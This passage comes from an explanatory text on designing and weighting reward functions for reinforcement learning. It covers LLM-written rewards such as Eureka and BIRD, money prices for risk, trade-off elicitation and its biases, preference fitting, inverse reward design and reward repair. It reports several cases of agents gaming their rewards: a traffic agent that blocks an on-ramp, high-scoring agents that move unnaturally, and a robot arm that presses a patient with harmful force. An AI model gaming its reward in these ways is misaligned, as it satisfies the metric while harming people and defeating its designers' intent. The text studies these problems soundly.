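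Once the task metric is separate from the reward, a computer can do the tuning. Dierkes and colleagues searched for reward weights and hyperparameters together and judged each combination by a task objective that the agent was not trained on. In one test, they used the algorithm SAC to train a simulated humanoid to walk as far as possible. The median score was 3,273 with default settings, 5,284 after tuning only the reward weights, 4,881 after tuning only the hyperparameters and 6,033 after tuning both. In two easier tasks, tuning both generally brought no further improvement.

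### Tuning by language models

That method only adjusts the numbers in an existing formula. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, also writes the formula. It prompts a language model, originally GPT-4, with a description of the task and the simulator's source code to write 16 reward functions as computer programs. It trains an agent on each and keeps the reward function whose agent scores best on the task metric. The language model then receives a summary of how each term of that reward changed during training and writes 16 new versions. Each run has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues made five runs for each task.

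The language model can change a coefficient, change the form of a term or add a new term. In one example, a robot hand has to rotate an object. The reward began as a sum of two terms, one for the object's rotation and one for the distance of the fingertips, and ended as

0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spinning too fast.

Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because the algorithm's hyperparameters had been set to suit their rewards.

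Eureka automates the trial and error but keeps the task metric separate from the reward, as Booth and colleagues recommend. It can still overfit rewards to one algorithm, since it selects them by how well that algorithm learns from them. Ma and colleagues accept that a reward's effectiveness depends on the algorithm, and give this as a reason for showing the language model the training history of each reward term.

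Many variants followed. In October 2026, researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic published BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 of them in a common framework. They compared six on 21 simulated robot tasks. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The results of the other five were hard to tell apart.

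Additional rounds brought diminishing returns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this is probably because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients instead of changing the structure. Language models therefore do much the same thing as the human designers in section 1.

The researchers also measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, which came with the simulator and was never shown to the language model. On a scale where 0 means equivalent and unrelated rewards score about 0.7, most methods began at around 0.2 on a set of robot-arm tasks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The distance was also almost unrelated to how well the trained agents performed. So the search found rewards that were better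 for training without getting closer to the reference. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the reference reward itself contains hints in addition to stating the task.

Another experiment fixed the budget at 16 reward functions and varied the number of rounds. On seven of ten tasks, it made little difference whether Eureka wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. On three of the harder tasks, a single round without feedback did worst. This suggests that feedback from trained agents helps mainly when the first attempts haven't already solved the task.

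The researchers tested 30 design choices taken from existing methods or from their own ideas, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

Most of the others, including several the researchers had expected to work, showed no clear benefit. A short trial-and-error search through 24 combinations of simple choices then produced the two best methods in the comparison.

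Agents with high scores didn't always behave well. Two of the paper's authors watched recordings and rated whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. Of 67 agents trained to walk or crawl with a humanoid body, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters agreed more closely on completion (a correlation of 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54).

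Two raters are too few to establish what people in general would consider natural, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on their taste. The researchers wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reference reward as the best trained agents. In a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, one agent scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. This agent did poorly on the simulator's separate reward for what patients prefer, which the search hadn't been using.

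## Setting weights from prices, lotteries and stated trade-offs

Before training, a designer can also set the weights by putting a price on every attribute, asking people how much risk they would accept, or asking them how much of one attribute they would give up for another. These questions are about outcomes, so the answers don't depend on the learning algorithm.

### Expressing everything in money

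Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every attribute in the same unit, money, so that the designer can add them without weights. The utility of a trip would be the change it causes in the expected net profit of all stakeholders. Where something has no market price, such as a smooth ride, the designer would use what people are willing to pay for it. Researchers already use money as the reward in tasks such as stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so for driving.

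Governments routinely price even the risk of death, using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. This price applies only to small changes in risk, and isn't the amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

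The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. It was $11.6 million for 2020, the figure that Knox and colleagues cite, and $9.1 million for 2012. The Center for Progressive Reform explains that economists usually work out such values from wages. If a job adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more than a similar safe job, the implied value is $10 million. This assumes that workers understand the risk and accept it voluntarily. Estimates range from $1 million or less to $10 million or more.

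The example below compares two ways of driving the same route. The passenger would pay $12 to arrive and values time at $20 an hour. All the numbers are invented except the value of a statistical life.

| | Slow trip | Fast trip |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Time | 18 minutes: −$6.00 | 15 minutes: −$5.00 |
| Fuel | −$1.00 | −$1.30 |
| Risk of a death | 4 in 100 million: −$0.57 | 10 in 100 million: −$1.42 |
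| Total | $4.43 | $4.28 |

The slow trip is better by 15 cents, and both trips are better than staying parked, which scores 0. The sum has to include the value of arriving, because without it every trip would have a negative total and the car would do best to stay parked.

The prices are still weights. In the table's units, the reward function has a weight of −0.33 on each minute, −1 on each dollar of fuel and −14,200,000 on each death. But each number now has a meaning outside the reward function, so other people can check it.

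The slow trip causes a death only once in 25 million trips, so an agent penalized $14.2 million only when someone dies would almost never receive the penalty during training. The designer would probably have to estimate how dangerous each situation is and penalize the car for the risk as it arises.

### Objections to a common currency

Willingness to pay depends on wealth. In the example, the fast trip is better if the passenger's time is worth more than about $23 an hour. A car that used each passenger's own valuation would therefore drive more dangerously for people with high incomes, and pedestrians would bear some of the extra risk. The designer can avoid this by using one value for everyone, as the Department of Transportation does for the risk of death. But the department's figure still rises with national income, so a poorer country using the same method would put a lower price on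 its citizens' lives.

Using a single value is also a political choice. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. PolicyRisk (2026) reports that the commission withdrew it in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. A designer who uses an official price also accepts the political decisions behind it, though at least those decisions are public.

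Some harms have no reliable price. The US Department of Transportation publishes values for travel time, including separate values for walking and waiting, but a designer would have to ask passengers what they would pay to avoid a frightening ride. Answers to such questions can be badly inconsistent. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes a study in which Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips asked people what they would pay for car safety devices. On average, people offered only 20% more for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If the offers were $120 and $100, people would be paying $1 million per injury prevented for the first device and $2.5 million for the second.

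Stakeholders also differ. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents, among others, and note that their interests may deserve different weights in different places. They suggest that ideal reward design might need many reward functions, or one that takes local context as an input. Adding up dollars across these groups gives every group's dollars equal weight, so it approves a trip that gains the passenger $5 and costs a cyclist $4 in added risk, even if nobody compensates the cyclist.

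Pricing outcomes in money doesn't determine the form of the utility function either. If two harms interact, as being hurt and being stranded may (section 2), the designer needs a separate price for the combination.

### Asking how much risk is acceptable

A designer who doesn't trust prices can ask a different question: how often could this car crash before it would be better to leave it parked? The answer determines the collision penalty. Let arriving safely score 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −c. A car that crashes once for every N safe trips earns N − c over those N + 1 trips, while a parked car earns 0. The two are equally good when

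c = N.

So a designer who accepts at most one crash per 1,000 safe trips needs a crash penalty of 1,000. Section 6 used the same indifference equation to test existing rewards, and this section uses it to set weights.

The penalty needed for a collision depends on what counts as a trip. The estimate for drunk teenage drivers in section 6 was roughly 2,000 km per collision. If each arrival earns 1 point, matching even that record requires a penalty of about 200 points for 10 km trips and about 2,000 for 1 km trips. With a penalty of 200, a car that makes both kinds of trip would accept a crash every 200 km on the short ones. Giving 0.1 points for each kilometre of a completed trip instead would make the car accept the same crash rate per kilometre on both.

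The crash penalty also depends on the score for staying parked. Suppose staying parked scores −1 because the passenger misses an appointment, and the designer would still accept no more than one crash per 999 safe trips. Staying parked 1,000 times scores −1,000, so 999 arrivals at +1 each and one crash must also total −1,000, which requires a crash penalty of 1,999.

The designer can repeat the question for each kind of crash. An answer of one scraped bumper per 50 trips gives a penalty of 50, and one broken leg per 100,000 trips gives a penalty of 100,000. Each time, the designer should ask the person to imagine that only this kind of crash can happen, or the person may count the same harm in several answers.

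The method also works with money. In the example above, the slow trip is worth $5 before counting the risk. At $14.2 million per death, the trip stops being worth taking if the risk exceeds one death per 2.84 million trips. A designer who finds this rate far too high or too low has reason to doubt one of the prices.

### Lotteries for a function that isn't additive

The same kind of question gives the constants in the utility function with a product term from section 2,

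U = a·u₁ + b·u₂ + (1 − a − b)·u₁·u₂,

where u₁ is 1 if the car arrives and u₂ is 1 if there is no collision. The designer offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. If the gamble succeeds the car arrives safely, which has a utility of 1, and if it fails the car crashes short of the goal, which has a utility of 0. The expected utility of the gamble is then just its probability of success.

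- Staying parked for certain is as good as the gamble when the probability of success is 0.99. So b = 0.99.
- Arriving for certain, but after a collision, is as good as the gamble when the probability of success is 0.004. So a = 0.004.

The coefficient of the product is 1 − 0.004 − 0.99 = 0.006. A weighted sum would require a = 0.01, so this person's preferences are not additive. On a scale where staying parked scores 0 and arriving safely scores 1, crashing short of the goal scores −99 and arriving after a collision scores −98.6. Arriving is therefore worth 1 point on a trip without a collision and only 0.4 points after one.

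Gambles can also show whether an attribute should enter as a straight line or a curve. Suppose trips last between 20 and 40 minutes, and a passenger thinks a guaranteed 30-minute trip is as good as a 60% chance of 20 minutes and a 40% chance of 40. If 20 minutes scores 1 and 40 minutes scores 0, then 30 minutes scores 0.6, whereas a straight line would give it 0.5.

Answers to these questions can be unreliable because of how people respond to probabilities. Baron reports that the certainty effect, a tendency to overweight certain outcomes, seems to distort answers about hypothetical gambles. Staying parked is the certain outcome here, so the effect would make the penalty too large. More generally, people seem to treat probabilities between 0 and 1 as more alike than they are. This can cause large errors for rare crashes, because success rates of 0.999 and 0.9999 look similar but imply penalties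 of 999 and 9,999. Asking for the number of safe trips per crash at least makes the difference visible.

### Swing weighting

Many people would find it easier to compare certain outcomes than gambles. How important each attribute is depends on how much of each is at stake (section 6). *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another, an amount that a statement like "time matters more than comfort" does not specify.

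In swing weighting, people compare changes of stated size in different attributes. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends swing weighting for this reason and calls it the critical element in exploring trade-offs. The procedure for a taxi trip could go as follows.

1. The designer writes down the worst and best realistic level of each attribute.
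2. The passenger imagines a trip with every attribute at its worst and chooses the one they would most like to move to its best level. This swing scores 100.
3. The passenger scores the other swings relative to it. A swing worth half as much scores 50.
4. The designer divides each score by the size of the swing to get a weight per unit.

| Attribute | Worst | Best | Score for the swing | Weight |
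|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $15 | $5 | 100 | 10 per dollar |
| Time | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 | 3 per minute |
| Hard stops | 10 | 0 | 15 | 1.5 per stop |

For this passenger, a minute is worth 30 cents and avoiding a hard stop is worth half a minute. The last step assumes that every minute counts the same. If some minutes matter more than others, the designer also needs a curve for the value of time.

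If the worst trip takes 60 minutes instead of 40, the swing in time doubles to 40 minutes, so its score should rise to 120 and the weight should stay at 3 per minute. A passenger who thinks only about importance may still say that time is 60% as important as the fare. Dividing 60 by 40 minutes gives a weight of 1.5, which halves the value of a minute even though the passenger's preferences haven't changed. According to Baron, Keeney calls this insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake".

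### Biases in the answers

Swing weighting reduces this mistake but doesn't remove it. In the experiments in Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), people weighed a job's salary against its vacation days. As Baron describes them, salary always ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, while vacation ranged from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 in another. Doubling the range of vacation days should have doubled their weight relative to salary. When people simply rated importance, the relative weight didn't rise at all. With swing weights, it rose but less than doubled.

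Fischer also tested the trade-off procedure, in which people adjust one option until it matches another. Suppose one taxi trip takes 20 minutes and costs $15. Another takes 40 minutes, and its fare is lowered from $15 until the passenger finds the trips equally good. If that happens at $9, saving 20 minutes is worth $6, which agrees with the swing weights above. In Fischer's test, the weights from this procedure also changed with the range, though again by too little, and they were higher for the most important attribute than swing weights were.

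Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, offer a possible reason. People tend to stay too close to a starting value, which psychologists call anchoring. A passenger who starts from $15 may stop at $10 instead of $9, which lowers the value of a minute from 30 cents to 25 and makes the fare look more important. They suggest asking a second set of questions that compares each attribute with the least important one. For example, the designer could ask how much shorter a 40-minute trip would have to be to match the improvement from ten hard stops to none. The swing weights imply 5 minutes. A passenger who stops too early, at 4, makes time look more valuable instead of less. The designer then chooses the weights that best fit both sets of answers.

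Sun and colleagues tested this with 336 people choosing an apartment. Anchoring significantly affected the weights, and asking both sets of questions reduced this effect. Nobody knows the true weights in a study like this, so it measures whether the answers agree with one another, not whether they are right.

Swing weights may err in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work by Rezaei on a task with known correct weights, where swing weighting underweighted the more important attributes and overweighted the less important ones. A designer could therefore use both methods and treat the two results as a range of defensible rates, as in section 6.

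The context of a question can also change the answer. Baron asked 53 people about buying a CD player or a television and calculated what their answers implied about the value of their time.

| Purchase | Journey to the shop | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $90 CD player | 30 minutes instead of 90 | $15.68 |
| $90 CD player | 60 minutes instead of 90 | $21.63 |
| $270 television | 30 minutes instead of 90 | $29.44 |
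| $270 television | 60 minutes instead of 90 | $38.86 |

People valued the same hour of travel to a shop at nearly twice as much when the purchase cost three times as much. They seem to have judged the money as a share of the price. A designer who asks about time on a $10 taxi ride could therefore get a much lower value for an hour than one who asks about a $300 journey.

Baron prefers to show people their inconsistencies and let them decide what to change. If someone says that a minute is worth 30 cents and that avoiding a hard stop is worth half a minute, then avoiding a hard stop should be worth 15 cents. If they also say they would pay $1 to avoid one, at least one of the three answers must change. In a study of health by Baron and colleagues, people raised no serious objections to such checks, and the results of different methods agreed more often once people had adjusted their answers.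 Keeney and Raiffa had expected this, because people usually feel less sure of some answers than of others.

### Comparing invented trips

Shi and Knox (2026) adapt these methods to reward functions in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. To choose the attributes, they follow Keeney in listing the objectives for a task and asking why each one matters until they reach objectives that matter for their own sake. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". They then set the weights of a linear reward with "would you rather" questions about invented trips.

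The designer picks each question so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. Suppose there are two attributes, trip time and hard stops, and avoiding a hard stop is worth between 0 and 120 seconds. The designer asks whether the person would accept a trip that is 60 seconds longer to avoid one stop. If so, the value is between 60 and 120 seconds, and the designer next asks about 90. Seven questions narrow the value down to within a second. With more attributes, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of weights, for a given precision on each weight.

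The method skips any question whose answer follows from earlier answers, so the answers can't contradict one another. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also removes the checks that Baron recommends. If the person answers the 60-second question wrongly, the method relies on that answer in choosing every later question, and no contradiction ever appears. A few redundant questions would take little effort and might catch the mistake.

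*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a similar method on highway driving, insulin doses for diabetes, and pandemic lockdown rules. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of attributes and a likely range for each. The method then generates outcomes by choosing random values within these ranges and collects preferences between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two attributes, which should make them easier to compare. Many of the outcomes could never happen, but a choice between impossible outcomes can still reveal an exchange rate between attributes.

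The researchers used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (section 7) to compare the resulting reward functions with a known correct one on 500 real trajectories. The rewards from invented outcomes matched the correct ranking far better than rewards that a language model wrote directly, and at least as well as rewards from methods that asked about real trajectories. Giving the language model a very detailed description of the correct reward often produced a reward no better aligned than giving it no description.

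These tests used answers from the correct reward function, sometimes with random errors, or from a language model that had read a description of the objectives, rather than from people. Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but anchoring and insensitivity to range push answers the same way each time, so asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't remove their effect.

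## Inferring weights from people's choices

The "would you rather" questions in section 8 replace stated weights with choices, but that method assumes every answer is correct. A statistical model can allow for mistakes, and it can also infer weights from other kinds of choice, such as demonstrations of good driving or the reward functions that designers have already written.

### Fitting weights to comparisons

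The standard model is the one that section 5 used for language models, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a linear reward, let X_A and X_B be the lists of attribute totals for two trips, and let w·X be a trip's weighted sum. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·X_A − w·X_B)

where σ is the sigmoid function from section 5, which turns a difference in returns into a probability.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. A common method changes the weights a little after each choice:

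new w = old w + η·(1 − P)·(X_chosen − X_rejected)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made, and η sets the size of the step. The less the model expected the choice, the more the weights change.

Suppose Trip A takes 20 minutes with four hard stops, Trip B takes 25 minutes with one, and the passenger picks Trip B. The weights start at −0.2 per minute and −0.2 per hard stop, and η is 0.01.

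| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each minute | −0.200 | −0.170 |
| Weight on each hard stop | −0.200 | −0.218 |
| Return of Trip A | −4.80 | −4.27 |
| Return of Trip B | −5.20 | −4.47 |
| Probability of choosing Trip B | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The estimated value of avoiding a stop has risen from 1 minute to 1.28 minutes. The passenger accepted five extra minutes to avoid three stops, which implies a value of at least 1.67 minutes per stop. More choices like this one would push the estimate past 1.67.

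Only the ratios between the weights affect how a reward ranks trips (section 6). In the Bradley-Terry model, however, the overall size of the weights also determines how close the predicted choice probabilities are to 0 or 1, so it reflects how consistently people choose.

This makes the crash penalty hard to infer, because almost everyone prefers a parked car to a crashed one. A gap of 10 points already predicts that people will choose the crash only once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few hundred answers can't distinguish a penalty of 10 from one of 1,000, although the two lead to very different driving. To learn the penalty's size, the designer has to include gambles like those in section 8.

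A modest number of questions can be enough to infer weights for attributes that people do trade off. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) needed about 40 comparisons per person to learn weights for allocating donor hearts. They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, rather than choose which patient should get a heart. Under the combined weights, current US policy achieves 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, and a policy optimised for those weights achieves 95%. These percentages don't show whether the weights are right, because they are calculated from the weights themselves.

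The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people judge a trip by its total reward, which is doubtful for short clips. Two clips can contain the same rewards, yet one may end with the car about to hit something. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested this assumption on 1,812 human comparisons. Besides the rewards within a clip, people considered the best return possible from where it ended and, to a lesser extent, from where it began. Showing whole trips avoids most of this problem, because nothing follows the end of the trip.

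### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers weights from examples of good behaviour. In a widely used version by Ziebart and colleagues, the probability that a demonstrator takes trip τ is proportional to e^(w·X(τ)), so better trips are more likely but mistakes are possible. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's predicted trips have the same average attributes as the demonstrations.

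Many sets of weights can explain the same behaviour. If every weight is zero, all behaviour is equally good, so any demonstration is optimal. Among the three policies in section 4, the fast one is best for every weight on progress above 0.5, so watching someone choose it can't show whether the weight is 0.6 or 0.9. Demonstrations on dry roads give no information about the weight on skidding.

### Treating a tuned reward as evidence

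A hand-tuned reward function leaves the same kind of uncertainty. If the designer tuned it only on dry roads, its weight on skidding never affected anything the designer saw. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the tuned weights as evidence about the designer's true weights, but only for the setting where the designer tuned them.

Let v be the weights the designer wrote, and let X̄ be the average attributes of the behaviour that v produces in the training setting. The method assumes that a designer with true weights w is more likely to write v if the resulting behaviour is good:

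P(v | w) ∝ exp(β·w·X̄)

where β measures how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | v) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·X̄) / Z(w).

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have written. Dividing by it prevents w from gaining probability just by giving every behaviour a high score. The designer's numbers enter the formula only through X̄, so only the behaviour they produced in training matters.

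Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer never thinks to penalise it. On a new map with lava, a robot that maximises the reward as written drives through it. Under inverse reward design, the weight on lava could be almost anything, so a robot that plans for the bad possibilities goes around. In another test, two sensors that always agreed in training disagree about some squares, and the robot heads for a target on which they agree.

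This caution can be excessive, because unfamiliar things are often harmless. A car that drove this way might not cross a wet road. The method also depends on the designer doing a fairly good job in the training setting, but about half of the experts in section 7's grid study submitted rewards that failed in at least one layout.

Tuning is hard partly because a change that fixes the behaviour in one setting can break it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment, and combines the rewards by multiplying their probabilities. For example, if good behaviour requires a hard stop to be worth at least 1.67 minutes on one route and at most 3 on another, the combined estimate falls between the two, without the designer having to find a single value that works on both.

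Participants tried both approaches on grid maps and on a robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and of fragile objects. Working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average. In new environments, the gap in true reward between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was also 69.8% smaller. In the grid study, participants always used the new approach first, so practice should have favoured the old one. But they were copying behaviour the researchers showed them, which is easier than deciding what good behaviour is. In follow-up tests the improvements were smaller, with 25.7% less time and a 43.6% smaller gap. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant attributes, and otherwise the two approaches did about equally well.

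He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, also let the computer choose the next environment. It picks the one where the designer's answer should narrow down the weights most, which tends to be one where the current reward fails. In a simplified task where a car must merge into the left lane, this improved the car's behaviour in new situations more quickly.

### A score to guide manual tuning

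Designers can also keep setting the weights themselves and get feedback on how well they match someone's preferences. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from section 7 gives this feedback as a rank correlation. With ties, its full formula is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + T_r)(P + Q + T_h)]

where P and Q again count the pairs on which the person and the reward function agree and disagree. T_r counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and T_h counts pairs tied only for the person. The designer doesn't need many trajectories. In the Hungry Thirsty task, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

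In Muslimani and colleagues' first study (section 7), people only chose between two finished reward functions. In a later study, 11 practitioners set all eight weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the preferred video clip in each of 148 pairs, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs with the preferred clip marked. Everyone could see the returns their weights gave each clip, and six could also see the coefficient. The researchers then trained five agents on each participant's final reward function.

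| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average landing success | 20% | 63% |
| Success for each participant | 0, 0, 0, 0, 99% | 0, 17, 60, 99, 100, 100% |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |
| Average workload, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

Muslimani and colleagues call the difference in landing success statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.042, but their test is one-sided, so it counts only results in favour of the coefficient. The 11 results can be divided into groups of five and six in 462 ways, and 21 of these (4.5%) favour the coefficient at least as strongly as the real division. Counting equally strong results in the other direction doubles this to 9.1%, above the usual 5% threshold. The p-value of 0.018 for workload is also one-sided, but it stays below the threshold when doubled.

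The study is therefore encouraging evidence that the coefficient helps, but it can't show by how much, because one more success in the first group would have doubled that group's average.

A high coefficient didn't guarantee a good agent either. One participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward scored 0.73, but agents trained on it landed successfully only 17% of the time. Another participant's reward scored 0.62, and its agents always succeeded. The coefficient measures whether a reward ranks behaviour correctly, but a reward that does so can still be given too rarely for an agent to learn from it.

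### Learning the weights from the same score

Since people still needed 44 adjustments on average, Muslimani and colleagues also had a computer find the weights. The coefficient itself is awkward to optimise because it changes only when two trips swap places in the ranking. Their substitute, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

y·tanh(G₁ − G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trips, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the person preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so small changes in the weights always change the score a little.

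Soft-TAC differs from the Bradley-Terry fit mainly in how it handles answers that contradict the current weights. If the weights score the trip a person rejected 5 points above the one they chose, the pull towards correcting the weights is 0.99 under Bradley-Terry but only 0.0002 under Soft-TAC, where 1 is the strongest possible pull. Under Soft-TAC, such an answer therefore has almost no effect on the weights.

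The fitting method can change the learned weights a lot. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues learned the weight on progress from 1,429 comparisons in which the faster lap always won, keeping the other weights fixed. Bradley-Terry gave a weight of about 0.5 and Soft-TAC about 7, while the game's default reward uses 1. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC weight averaged 270 seconds a lap, compared with 277 for Bradley-Terry and 276 for the default. In Lunar Lander, the results for the two learned rewards differed less clearly. Agents landed successfully 72% of the time with Soft-TAC and 60% with Bradley-Terry, over five runs each, while those trained with the default reward landed successfully every time.

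Ignoring contradictory answers makes sense if they are mistakes. But an answer may also contradict the weights because the person cares about a combination of attributes that no weighted sum can express. In that case, Soft-TAC discards evidence that the linear model is wrong.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hand-written rewards often get most of a task right, so learning a new one from scratch wastes useful information. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the original reward and learn a correction to add to it at each step. In one of their tasks, an agent controls self-driving cars to keep traffic flowing well on a highway. The hand-written reward is average speed, and the agent learns to block an on-ramp so that other cars can't join and slow the traffic.

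The method first trains an agent on the current reward. A person then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and the algorithm updates the correction to fit these comparisons. It keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. On the other pairs, it tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raise the reward of the better one, because reward hacking usually means that bad behaviour gets too much reward.

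Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on traffic control, insulin doses, pandemic lockdowns and a small gardening task. After two updates, it did better than every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in three of the four tasks, and matched the best alternative in traffic control. The preferences came from a known correct reward with random errors, so the tests don't show how well the method works with real people's preferences. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

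The correction is a neural network that can depend on combinations of attributes, so this method can do more than change weights. However, nobody can read exchange rates from the network.

### When people judge by requirements

Most of the methods above fit a linear reward. If people judge conjunctively, the fitted weights only approximate their judgments and depend on which comparisons they saw.

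Suppose someone cares about arriving only if there has been no collision, and compares pairs of trips that differ only in whether the car arrives. If neither trip has a collision, this person has an 88% chance of picking the trip where the car arrives, which corresponds to a weight of 2. If both trips have a collision, the person picks at random, which corresponds to a weight of 0. A linear reward has only one weight for arriving, so the fit averages over the two kinds of pair.

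| Pairs without a collision | How often the person picks the trip that arrives | Fitted weight on arriving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 84% | 1.68 |

If the trips come from an untrained agent that often crashes, the fitted weight on arriving will be close to zero. More comparisons of the same kind only make this compromise more precise. The designer can detect the problem by fitting the weights separately to pairs with and without collisions. Adding "arrived without a collision" as an attribute, as in section 2, would fix it here, with a weight of 2 on the new attribute and 0 on arriving. The designer could also learn a separate reward for each requirement and combine them with the log-sigmoid rule from section 5.

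Demonstrations can mislead even more when a driver judges each policy by the lower of its two scores. In the example from section 4, this driver would choose the middle policy, which no positive weights select. Weights of −1 on both attributes do select it, because it then scores −0.8 and the other two score −1. An algorithm that can choose the signs of the weights would therefore infer that the driver dislikes both progress and safety.

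Research on consumer choice suggests that such judgements are common. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) gives the example of someone who considers only homes below a certain rent and within a certain distance of work, and reports that such rules are quite prevalent in the literature. According to Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009), people may also use requirements to eliminate most options and then weigh up the rest.

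The most direct evidence on the fitted weights comes from Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*. They varied how many apartments people chose from, then fitted a model of their choices in which good attributes make up for bad ones. The weights changed with the number of options, as the theory predicted for people who were eliminating options instead of trading off attributes. They also expected the model to predict choices less accurately when people eliminated options, but their data didn't support this. A designer who checks only how well a linear reward predicts people's choices could therefore miss that its weights change with the number of options.

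Asking people to compare two trips at a time may also hide how they normally judge. People tend to trade attributes off against each other when they have few options and to eliminate options when they have many, and a pair is the smallest set they can choose from. *Correlation Conflict and Choice* (1993) predicts that people also make more trade-offs when options that are better on one attribute are worse on another, as they are in questions designed to find exchange rates.

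The heart-transplant study provides some evidence for linear rewards. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models each participant's answers and written explanations, and no model predicted the participant's choices better than the fitted weights did. But participants compared pairs of system-wide results, where all-or-nothing requirements may matter less than on a single car trip. The study also judged the weights by predictive accuracy, which failed to reveal the problem with apartments.

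Zilberstein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for assuming linearity. If people's utility functions can take any form in which improving an attribute never makes things worse, the information needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. This is a good argument for assuming a simple form, but not specifically a linear one, because a conjunction with one threshold per attribute is also simple.

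Part of the difficulty comes from forcing people to choose. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities that can conflict, such as saving the most lives and protecting family. It shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case in which such conflicts have no effect beyond random noise. Flanigan and Si also simulated people with conflicting priorities who were forced to choose. Some of these simulated people resolved the conflict at random or by following their most important priority, and the learned preferences were then much less accurate by some measures.

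Some priorities can't appear in a single comparison. Someone may want a fleet of cars not to put most of its risk on one neighbourhood, but no pair of trips shows how the fleet's risk is distributed.

Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If someone in the example above answered "no preference" whenever both trips had a collision, the designer would see directly that arriving no longer mattered in those cases. Without that option, the person would choose at random, and the model would average those choices.

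## Limits and priorities in place of weights

### A limit and its multiplier

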